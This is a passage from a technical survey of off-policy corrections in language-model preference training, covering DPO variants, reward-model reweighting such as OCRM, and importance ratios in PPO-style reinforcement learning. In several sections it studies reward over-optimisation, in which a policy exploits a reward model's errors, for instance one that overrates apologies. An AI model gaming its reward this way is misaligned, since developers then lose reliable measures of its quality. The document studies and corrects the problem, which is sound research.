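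Early stopping without a validation set is still useful. In a test on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred one 74.0% of the time after IS-DPO and 71.1% after DPO. However, IS-DPO assumes that the reference model generated the data. In the UltraFeedback experiments, other models generated it, so the denominator of the importance weights was at best an approximation.

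### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They measure coverage by E_π[π/π_ref], the average ratio over the new model's responses. This equals E_ref[(π/π_ref)²], the second moment of the weights, or 1 + χ². In Model 1, giving c a probability of 1% adds only 0.16 to the KL divergence but raises the second moment from about 1 to 100,000.

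Their method, χPO, penalises both divergences. It changes DPO only by replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. With β = 0.1, both methods need this term to differ by 20 between the preferred and rejected responses to predict a preference of 88%. If the rejected response keeps its probability under the reference, DPO must make the preferred one 485 million times as likely as under the reference, while χPO must make it about 18 times as likely.

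The χPO loss also differs between the two models in the table, at 0.63 for Model 1 and 0.66 for Model 2, because the added z depends on the total probability that a and b still have. When both probabilities are close to zero, z contributes almost nothing and this advantage disappears.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any model that the data cover well, even if the data cover other models badly. The amount of data needed depends on the second moment for the comparison model. Methods without this caution generally need enough data for the worst-covered model that training might consider. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and Huang and colleagues show that no method can achieve the same guarantee for preferences in general.

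Methods with better guarantees have not always scored better. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO was the only earlier method to avoid over-optimisation at β = 0.01, and it had the best win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 6.9% against 6.3% for IS-DPO and 5.8% for DPO. But on the Anthropic data it scored 67.2%, below DPO.

### Methods that estimate a different ratio

Several methods use density ratios or token weights without correcting for who wrote the responses. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) drop the Bradley–Terry model and train the language model to match p⁺, the distribution of responses that people like. They assume that the reference model is a mixture of liked and disliked responses, π_ref = t · p⁺ + (1 − t) · p⁻, with the same t for every prompt. Training estimates p⁻/p⁺ with a logistic loss, much like the classifier method, and the model converges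 to p⁺ as the amount of data grows. The method needs only individual responses labelled good or bad, not pairs.

The mixture assumption keeps the target well covered because p⁺/π_ref, like a relative importance weight, can't exceed a fixed limit, here 1/t. But a constant t means the reference model does equally well on easy and hard prompts, which is implausible. The assumption also requires the labelled responses to represent the reference model's output, but the experiments trained Pythia and LLaMA models on versions of UltraFeedback.

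Higuchi and Suzuki's method matched or beat two other methods for unpaired data on four of five benchmarks. On paired data with the pairing discarded, it did about as well as DPO or slightly better. They had to modify the loss because sudden jumps in the gradient made training unstable, and their consistency proof covers the unmodified version. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) attributes the instability to a ratio that often diverges. Its method instead compares the liked responses with a mixture of liked and disliked ones, which keeps the ratio bounded.

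A good response can contain bad tokens, so token-level methods weight each token separately. In *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), the target P is an imaginary dataset in which all tokens in preferred responses have the same expected reward, and likewise all tokens in rejected ones. The method trains or prompts one model to favour good responses and another to favour bad ones. It estimates a token's reward from the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token, kept within fixed limits. Tokens with high estimated rewards count more in preferred responses and less in rejected ones. The weights multiply the log-ratios inside the DPO loss, so they change the reward rather than weight the pair as a whole.

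TIS-DPO outperformed the methods it was compared with on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation. Training the two helper models with DPO, one of them on reversed preferences, worked best. The main risk is that the weights can't be checked directly against the imaginary dataset, because nobody can sample from it.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) criticises TIS-DPO for modelling preferences between whole responses. It assumes instead that at each position the next token of the preferred response beats the next token of the rejected one, given the text before each. Training matches the ratio of the two token probabilities to the ratio that these preferences imply. Because the two tokens follow different text, the formula also corrects for how promising each response already was before that position, using estimates from a small added network. The method improved quality,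 stability and diversity in tests of instruction following, safety and summarisation. But raters judged only whole responses. The fiftieth token of one answer often has no meaningful counterpart in the other, and the preferred answer may have won despite its fiftieth token.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have the current model write new responses and have someone compare them. Zhou and colleagues tested a mixture of responses from the model and from GPT-4-turbo. The model wrote five responses to each prompt before preference training began, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six. The table shows win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

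| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| DPO, other models' responses | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| WPO, other models' responses | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| DPO, mixture with own responses | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| WPO, mixture with own responses | 42.0% | 45.8% |

For DPO, the new data added 17 points for Mistral and 16 for Llama, while weighting the old data added about 4 and 6. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using the model's own responses, because the new data also included answers and scores from GPT-4-turbo, the model the benchmark compares against. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the model's own responses, Llama did better than with other models' responses but Mistral did slightly worse, probably because its own responses were poor. They conclude that weighting does not close the gap.

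Fresh responses can help even without new labels. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, a hybrid method that applies the DPO loss to the old comparisons and computes a KL penalty on new responses from the current model. The penalty applies when Model 2 writes c, and no rater has to judge c. On summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model, but it requires generating text during training.

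A developer who can afford only a few hundred new comparisons can use them as a test. The log-ratios in DPO predict which of two responses a rater will prefer, so the developer can compare their accuracy on held-out old pairs and on new pairs that the current model wrote. With 200 new pairs, the accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If it is 75% on the old pairs and close to 50% on the new ones, the model is no longer learning to judge its own responses from the old comparisons, and more training on them is unlikely to help.

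## Correcting a reward model as the trained model changes

Over-optimisation also affects policies trained against a separate reward model, whose score often keeps rising after the responses stop improving. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between the score and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

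*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains the problem as distribution shift. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons used to fit the reward model, and a good fit to those comparisons doesn't guarantee accurate scores for such responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An error like this does little damage until training starts to favor the responses it overrates.

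### A score that rises while quality falls

Suppose responses come in three lengths, and people's true scores are 0 for 100 words, 2 for 200 words and 1 for 300 words. The reward model can only give b points per 100 words, so it can't represent these scores. Fitting it to unlimited comparisons of the old model's responses gives b = 0.94. The table shows what happens as training shifts the policy towards longer responses.

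| Policy | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | Reward-model score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Later | 5% | 45% | 50% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Final | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The old model mostly produced pairs of 100- and 200-word responses, where longer is better, but the later model mostly produces pairs of 200- and 300-word responses, where longer is worse. Importance weighting corrects for this shift by weighting the old model's 100–200 pairs by 0.11, its 100–300 pairs by 0.56 and its 200–300 pairs by 5. Refitting with these weights changes the length coefficient b to −0.37, so the reward model now prefers 200 words to 300.

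The corrected score is also higher for 100-word responses than for 200-word ones, which is wrong. A policy optimized far enough against the corrected score would write only 100-word responses, which have a true score of 0. The correction is therefore useful only while the policy stays close to the one for which the developer computed the weights.

### When weighting can help in theory

As with DPO, the weights would make no difference given enough data if the reward model could represent the true scores exactly, a classic result of Shimodaira. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extended this result to kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of fitting curves, in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They proved that the fitted function converges to the best available approximation under the weighted distribution. This approximation depends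 on the weights only if the method cannot represent the true function.

With limited data, weighting a model that can represent the truth is worse than unnecessary. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that ordinary unweighted fitting then has an excess loss on the target of order

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n,

where I_S and I_T measure how much one observation from the source or the target reveals about the parameters. They also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The result doesn't require the density ratio to have a maximum. Weighted fitting is the best choice in some cases where the model cannot represent the truth, but their guarantee for it does require a maximum.

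Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models come close to representing the truth, which would make weighting less useful. But reward models have at least one limit that size doesn't remove. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can agree with all three preferences. Reward models are also often smaller than the models they train and simpler than the human judgement they imitate. Weighting could therefore help, but how much depends on how large the errors are after an unweighted fit.

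### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). It needs no new responses or labels. If π₁ is the model that wrote the compared responses and π is the current policy, the reward model R minimises

(1/n) Σ w · [−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))].

This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by the correct pair weight w, with π₁ as the old model. Ideally the developer would refit the reward model after every policy update, which would cost far too much. OCRM instead works in rounds:

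1. Compute the weights for the old pairs. In the first round they all equal 1.
2. Train a new reward model on the old pairs with the weighted loss.
3. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
4. Train the policy on about 100,000 responses with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Then return to step 1.

Step 3 keeps the policy where the new reward model should be accurate. After each round the developer also resets PPO's optimiser and its value network, which predicts the expected reward, because both were adapted to the previous reward model. Three rounds took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

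The method comes with an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by no more than

4W · ℜₙ + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, and ℜₙ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels. Both terms shrink as n grows but are proportional to W. With the 278,496 pairs used in the experiments, scores between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 0.011 · W. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is useless once W exceeds about 60. If the new policy can give each token up to 1.1 times its old probability, a pair of 106-token responses can have a weight of about 600 million.

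Ackermann and colleagues first tested OCRM on a toy problem where an action is a point on a plane. The reward model was a network with four hidden units, much too small to fit the bumpy true reward. Ordinary PPO first improved the true reward and then made it worse. With unmodified importance weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. This result fits the theory well, since the reward model was too simple and the weights stayed manageable in two dimensions.

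The language-model tests covered the same six settings as the comparison of DPO with WPO, and a large reward model was again the labeller and judge. The table shows win rates against the reference responses.

| Task and model | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
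| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 6.9B runs replaced PPO with GRPO, a related method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Only the first row averages more than one run. Its standard deviation across three seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds of OCRM, so the 10.7-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is large in good part because the baseline was weak. PPO did worse there than DPO, which reached 64.8%. In another run, with GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

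### What produced the gain

The language-model runs barely used the importance weights, despite the method's name. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. Flattening alone reduces the weight of a pair with a log-ratio of 200 nats from about 10⁸⁷ to e^0.2, or about 1.22. The main runs also used relative weights, which limit the ratio to 10 before flattening. Since 10^0.001 is about 1.002, no pair in those runs could gain more than about 0.2% in influence. Pairs could lose somewhat more, since a log-ratio of −200 gives a weight of about 0.82.

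In the example with three lengths, this power would leave b at 0.94. Flattening alone corrects the reward model for a distribution proportional to π^0.001 · π₁^0.999, which is almost the same as the old model's. The error bound for the current policy therefore does not apply to these runs.

The effective sample size (ESS) would not reveal the problem. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 50 nats, the flattened weights vary by about 5%, and the ESS is about 277,800 out of 278,496. An analyst could read this as evidence of excellent overlap between the two policies, even though nearly all of the unmodified weight would fall on a few pairs.

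The paper suggests a rule of thumb for choosing the power. It likens the 0.001 used in its experiments to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response of 106 tokens. But that mean would require a power of 1/106, or about 0.009, and a pair of such responses would require half that. The power used was therefore roughly five to nine times smaller than the rule implies.

Stronger weights did not clearly change the result. The next table shows single two-round runs with Pythia 1B, using flattening alone.

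| Power | Weight at a log-ratio of 200 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.22 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.8 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 403 | 72.2% |

All four beat the PPO run in the same comparison, which had a win rate of 64.4%, but their win rates don't consistently rise or fall as the power increases. Their spread of about four points is not much more than the 2.9-point standard deviation between seeds.

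Moving the KL reference seems to explain most of the gain. In another single-seed comparison, PPO reached 59.6%, and resetting only the optimiser and value network gave 60.0%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, against 68.6% for two rounds of OCRM and 71.7% for three. The 1.1-point difference at two rounds is well within the noise. The further 3.1 points from the third round could come from the weights, the retraining, another move of the reference, or chance.

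None of the paper's tables include a control in which the reward model is retrained with equal weights. Retraining alone might help, because two reward models fitted to the same pairs can make somewhat different mistakes if the data is shuffled differently. A policy that has learned to exploit the old model's mistakes would then gain less from the new model. Training against several reward models at once can reduce over-optimisation partly for the same reason.

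A follow-up suggests that moving the reference matters even more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO on the same summarisation task and never retrained the reward model. The table shows the win rates with a fixed reference and with one periodically reset to the current policy.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reset reference |
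|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For both Pythia models, resets alone did at least as well as three rounds of OCRM in the earlier paper. For Qwen 1.5B (last row), resets didn't help, whereas OCRM had raised it from 80.5% to 89.6%. This is the best hint that retraining adds something beyond resets, although the OCRM figure comes from one run and the two papers used different algorithms and penalty strengths. The comparison also can't separate the effect of retraining from that of weighting.

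Resets appear to do more than weaken the KL penalty. With an unchanged reward r, the optimal policy after i rounds is proportional to π₁ · exp(i · r/β), the same as for a single round with a penalty of β/i. But neither a weaker penalty from the start nor one that weakened on that schedule matched the resets. The follow-up proposes that the longer training between resets moves the policy away from sharp peaks in the score, which are more likely to be reward model errors. In one run, the unchanged reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses as each round went on.

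That observation led to a method that directly penalises the size of the policy's gradient, so that training favours flatter regions. On chatbot prompts with Qwen 2.5 3B, it reached a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 49.2% for resets. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient would be misleading in a broad region where the reward model is wrong throughout, so the method could fail there.

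The experiments support using the whole OCRM procedure over ordinary PPO. They don't show that the importance weights contribute to its success, or that weights of a useful strength would fail. To find out whether the weights help, a researcher could run the procedure both with its weights and with every weight set to 1, using several seeds for each version, and test the resulting reward models on new comparisons.

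### Weights in networks that fit the training data fully

Even strong importance weights can lose their effect if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly influenced how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

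The reason lies in the logistic loss, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores. A point with weight w, margin m (its distance on the correct side of the boundary) and scale s then contributes approximately

w · exp(−s · m) = exp(−s · m + log w).

A weight of 256 (log w ≈ 5.5) has the same effect as reducing the margin by 0.55 when s is 10, but by only 0.0055 when s is 1,000. In simple linear networks, the boundary ends up maximising the smallest margin, whatever the importance weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained formally why the effect fades (*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, 2021).

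Byrd and Lipton found that stopping early or penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) preserved part of the effect of importance weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The strength of the penalty then influences how much the importance weights matter, and developers have no theory for how to set it. Removing examples from one class changed the network's predictions, but weighting could not undo that change.

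*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaced the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin. If a point with weight w and margin m contributes w/(s · m)^a, increasing the scale s shrinks every contribution by the same factor, so the weights keep their relative influence. With importance weights, this loss gave better accuracy than the logistic loss, and early stopping helped both.

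These findings probably don't explain the OCRM results. Byrd and Lipton had to train a language model for more than 100 passes before the most extreme weights stopped affecting it, whereas developers usually fine-tune such models for three or four passes. The reward models in the 2026 follow-up were trained on each pair only once. A developer who trains a reward model for many passes on a small set of comparisons has more reason to worry that the weights will stop having an effect, especially if the model reaches perfect accuracy on those comparisons. The computed weights and their ESS would look the same whether or not the weights still influenced the trained model.

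### Using unlabelled responses

Two other methods train the reward model on the new responses without requiring anyone to compare them. DIAL, introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), aims to give labelled source data and unlabelled target data similar representations inside the reward model. It adds two outputs to a language model. One predicts the usual reward and is trained on the labelled pairs. The other, a critic, is trained to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the source and target representations, which is the least average distance needed to move one distribution onto the other. Training then adjusts the representations to reduce this distance.

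Unlike a density ratio, the Wasserstein distance remains finite when the two distributions have no overlap. Wu and Choudhury prove that if the reward changes by no more than K per unit of distance between inputs, the target error is at most the source error plus K/2 times the Wasserstein distance. But their theorem uses the distance between the distributions of the prompts and responses themselves, which training can't change because it only affects how the model represents them.

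In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% for transfer from English to other languages, and from 67.1% to 70.3% for transfer from formal to noisy text. With ten labelled examples of safety preferences, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. For transfer from short arguments to long essays, it raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, but a reward model trained with labels on the essays reached 0.855.

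None of these tests involved a policy drifting during training, where DIAL's assumption is riskier. A translated answer should usually keep its score. But if a new policy has started to apologise in every response, the apology distinguishes the new responses from the old, and the reward model needs to detect it. Making the two sets look alike could erase that difference.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *MetaRM* that as training proceeds, the reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. Each step of their method first adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly so that its scores for the new policy's responses differ more. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old pairs at the adjusted parameters and uses that gradient to update the original ones. According to the paper's analysis, this also reweights the old data, but by how much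 each pair helps the model separate the new responses instead of by probability.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model went through several rounds of this. GPT-4 compared its responses with the initial model's, and the table shows the share it won.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | |
| Helpfulness | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | |
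| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

Human judgements followed a similar pattern. MetaRM seems to have only delayed over-optimisation, since results on every task eventually got worse. Dou and colleagues also found that MetaRM's best round for each task beat ordinary PPO, winning 62% of comparisons on summaries and losing 31%. Choosing the best round favours MetaRM, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of the nudge from the effect of the extra rounds.

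The method's target is also questionable. Scores may become more similar because the policy's responses have become more similar, in which case there is little to separate. Wider gaps between scores are useful only if the response people would prefer gets the higher score. The adjustment doesn't take those preferences into account, so only the old pairs tie the ranking to them.

### Fresh comparisons

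As with DPO, the most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's own responses. The developer can add them to the old pairs and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2. The main obstacle is cost, which several methods try to avoid by generating the labels automatically.

One of them, Reward Learning on Policy, samples several responses to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as preferred to one from another group. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented it, it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four settings. On summaries with Pythia 1B it reached 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points across seeds. If a policy has learned a bad habit, most of its responses will usually show it, and this labelling rule would reward the habit. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond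 Semantics* instead update the reward model during training with signals from the policy's training or internal state, again without new human judgements.

Human comparisons become outdated too, because the policy moves away from them as soon as training resumes. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites Wolf and colleagues, who found that over-optimisation persists even when developers repeat the whole cycle. A developer who plans to buy 10,000 comparisons would therefore do better to collect them in several batches during training than all at once.

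## Reusing old samples in reinforcement learning of language models

A policy's own responses go out of date too, often within a few updates. Reinforcement learning in its basic form assumes on-policy data, meaning that the model being updated wrote every response in the update. Training then follows the gradient of the expected reward,

E_π[A · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_{<t})],

where y_{<t} is the text before token t and the advantage A is the response's reward minus a baseline. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable. PPO predicts the baseline with its value network. GRPO uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, and divides the difference by their standard deviation.

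### Why the samples are never quite fresh

Generating text is slow, so developers usually update the model several times on each batch. In *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the training program split a batch of 512 responses into eight parts and updated the model once on each. By the eighth update, the model had changed seven times. At a typical step, the probability of the text up to a given token had roughly doubled or halved.

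Generation also runs in parallel with training, on machines that hold an older copy of the model. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that some agent tasks finish in minutes while others take hours or days. A long response can begin under one version of the model and end under another.

The third cause is training–inference mismatch. The engine that generates text (the sampler) and the one that computes updates (the trainer) order and round their arithmetic differently. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Developers often increase the mismatch by quantising the sampler, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save time and memory. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, the two engines can also choose different subnetworks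 for the same token. Some software keeps the order of operations fixed, but it slows generation.

### Four ratios for one response

Suppose a response has three tokens, and the new model gives them 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 times their old probabilities. The table shows four common ways to turn these ratios into weights, and the variance of each weight in the earlier two-token example, where the second moment grows by 1% per token.

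| Ratio | Weights on the three tokens | Variance at token 100 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Per token (PPO, GRPO) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Prefix product (CTPO) | 1.2, 1.08, 1.62 | 1.7 |
| Whole response | 1.62, 1.62, 1.62 | 21,000 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 1.17, 1.17, 1.17 | 0.00001 |

The per-token ratio corrects for how likely the new model is to choose each token given the text before it, but not for how likely it is to produce that text. Suppose the old model starts half of its solutions to a problem by guessing, and the new one only 10%. If the two models have the same token probabilities after either start, every later token has a ratio of 1, so training still weights those tokens as if half of the solutions started with a guess. The prefix ratio would give them a weight of 0.2 after a guess and 1.8 otherwise.

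Some papers assume that this bias is absent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, prove a result about per-token weights by assuming that the weights are unbiased. Their experiment still suggests that the weights have an effect. To stop the model's output from becoming too uniform, they tried sampling at the ordinary temperature and weighting towards a higher one, which worked, and sampling at the higher temperature and weighting back, which did not.

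The prefix ratio multiplies the token ratios up to and including the current token. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved that the prefix ratio is enough for an unbiased gradient if the advantage depends only on the text so far. Given that text, the product of the later ratios averages 1 under the old model, so including it only adds noise. In the example, the whole-response weight has about 12,000 times the variance of the prefix weight at token 100. When the two models are very close, this factor is only about the response length divided by the token's position, which is 10 here.

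Their training method, CTPO, doesn't quite meet the condition. Like GRPO, it gives every token an advantage based on the reward for the finished response, which also depends on what the old model wrote after that token. Only the whole-response ratio corrects for this, but its variance makes it impractical for long text, and most of its weights are small. In the example, a typical 1,000-token response has a weight of 0.007. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Advantage Matching* that the typical weight shrinks with length, and they welcome this as a push towards shorter reasoning.

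GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.62^(1/3) = 1.17 for the three-token response. This keeps the weights stable, but they are no longer importance weights and don't correct for either the token or the text before it. When responses in the example are 1,000 tokens long, nearly all the weights lie between 0.985 and 1.005, so they hardly distinguish one response from another.

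### How the error grows with length

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, give a limit on the error that per-token weighting leaves. Let J be the new model's true expected reward and L the value that per-token weighting assigns to it. Let ε_t be the largest total-variation distance between the two models' predictions for token t, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of next tokens. Then

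|J − L| ≤ 2A_max · (Σ_t ε_t)² ≤ A_max · T² · κ,

where A_max is the largest possible advantage, T is the length and κ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence. For a given drift per token, doubling the length quadruples the bound.

In the two-token example, the distance is 0.05 per token. At that distance, the bound for 1,000 tokens is 5,000 times A_max, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to a tenth of A_max would require a distance of about 0.0002 per token. The bound covers the worst case, and training often works at much larger distances.

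Hu and colleagues conclude that rejecting whole responses is better than rejecting single tokens, because removing a token doesn't change the text that later tokens follow. They keep the per-token weights but discard any response whose average drift exceeds a threshold. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model this way, it remained stable through 2,160 updates and finished with a score of 53.1% on the AMC 2023 competition problems. When they applied the same threshold to individual tokens, the score reached 51.9% and then fell to 26.3% by update 1,237.

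### Clipping, capping and masking

PPO limits how far one batch can move the model. For a token with ratio r, it maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip keeps r between the two limits and ε is usually 0.2. If the advantage is positive and r is already above 1.2, this value no longer depends on the model's parameters, so the token drops out of the update. A token with a negative advantage drops out below 0.8. PPO keeps tokens that have moved the wrong way, so that the update can bring them back.

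Truncated importance sampling keeps every token but caps its weight. Masked importance sampling drops any token whose ratio is outside a range. The table uses a cap of 2 and a range of 0.5 to 5, the settings in Marek and Ryabinin's comparison.

| Token ratio | PPO, positive advantage | PPO, negative advantage | Truncated | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | dropped | 0.3 | dropped |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
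| 1.5 | dropped | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | dropped | 8 | 2 | dropped |

The 8 in the PPO column is dangerous because one token can dominate the update. To prevent this, the verl library also drops tokens with a negative advantage when their ratio is above 3.

For the three-token response with a positive advantage, PPO drops only the last token. GSPO clips whole responses, with default limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, so it drops all three tokens because their geometric mean is 1.17. Such narrow limits make sense only because geometric means stay close to 1, and the limits are easy to set badly. When Hu and colleagues kept only responses with a geometric mean between 0.999 and 1.001, they lost up to 99% of their data and training collapsed. In the two-token example, the same limits would reject about 93% of 1,000-token responses.

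Many programs treat the two sources of mismatch separately. They recompute the old probabilities with the trainer, apply PPO clipping to the change since then, and use a masked or truncated ratio for the difference between the engines. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this removes too much. If a token's engine ratio is 2.5 and its update ratio is 0.4, the combined ratio is 1, but a mask with a limit of 2 on the engine ratio still drops the token.

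### Refining the ratio

Developers of large models have not settled on one method. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use per-token clipping, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO. Some researchers are trying to improve the ratio, and others are trying to do without it.

EPIC bases its clipping on r − 1 − log r, where r is the prefix ratio. This quantity is zero when r = 1 and grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction. Its average under the old model is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the text so far, because r averages 1 under the old model. EPIC allows larger values as the text gets longer, and adjusts the limit according to the probability the old model gave the text.

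Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, with three runs per method. The table shows average accuracy on four competition benchmarks.

| Method | Ratio used for clipping | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Per token, 0.8 to 1.2 | 28.65% |
| GSPO | Geometric mean | 32.84% |
| CTPO | Prefix | 33.98% |
| DAPO | Per token, 0.8 to 1.28 | 35.45% |
| EPIC | Prefix, with EPIC's limits | 39.34% |

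For each run they reported the checkpoint with the highest average on these same benchmarks, which inflates every method's score. A more accurate ratio doesn't seem to explain the ranking, since DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit, did better than CTPO, which uses the theoretically correct ratio. EPIC uses the prefix ratio to decide what to drop, but weights the remaining tokens by the ratio's geometric mean (1.2, 1.04 and 1.17 for the three-token response). With the unmodified prefix ratio as the weight, accuracy on one benchmark was about 31.3% instead of 33.3%. Which updates are dropped therefore probably matters more than the correction.

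Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation changes the numerator of the importance ratio by adding random noise of a learned size to every layer's inputs when computing the new model's probabilities. The noise flattens the model's predictions, so extreme ratios become rarer. Ye and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the KL divergence between the noisy model and the sampler if the noise is at least as large as the engine's error but too small to distort the model.

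The method was tested on maths with 16 updates per batch. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the per-token version averaged 37.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for masking and 35.8% for GRPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the whole-response version reached 67.5%, compared with 66.2% for GRPO and 65.3% for masking. The gains over the best alternative were therefore 1.5 and 1.3 points. The ratios are more stable partly because they are computed for a noisy version of the model, which is not the version that would be deployed.

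### Dropping the ratio

Marek and Ryabinin argue that the main danger is a small, persistent pull towards the sampler's probabilities. Suppose the trainer gives "yes" a probability of 0.50, rounding raises it to 0.51 in the sampler, and every response earns the same reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, but the sampler produces "yes" slightly too often, so the average update makes "yes" more probable. When the trainer reaches 0.51, the sampler receives the new parameters and gives 0.52, so the trainer's probability keeps rising. Learning from another model's fixed text is much safer, because that text stays the same as the learner gets closer to matching it.

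Exact per-token importance weights cancel this drift, but capping or masking them brings part of it back. Score centering cancels the drift without using an importance ratio. It takes each token's gradient and subtracts the average gradient that the sampler's own probabilities would produce at that point. The trainer can calculate this average almost exactly from the sampler's 128 most probable tokens.

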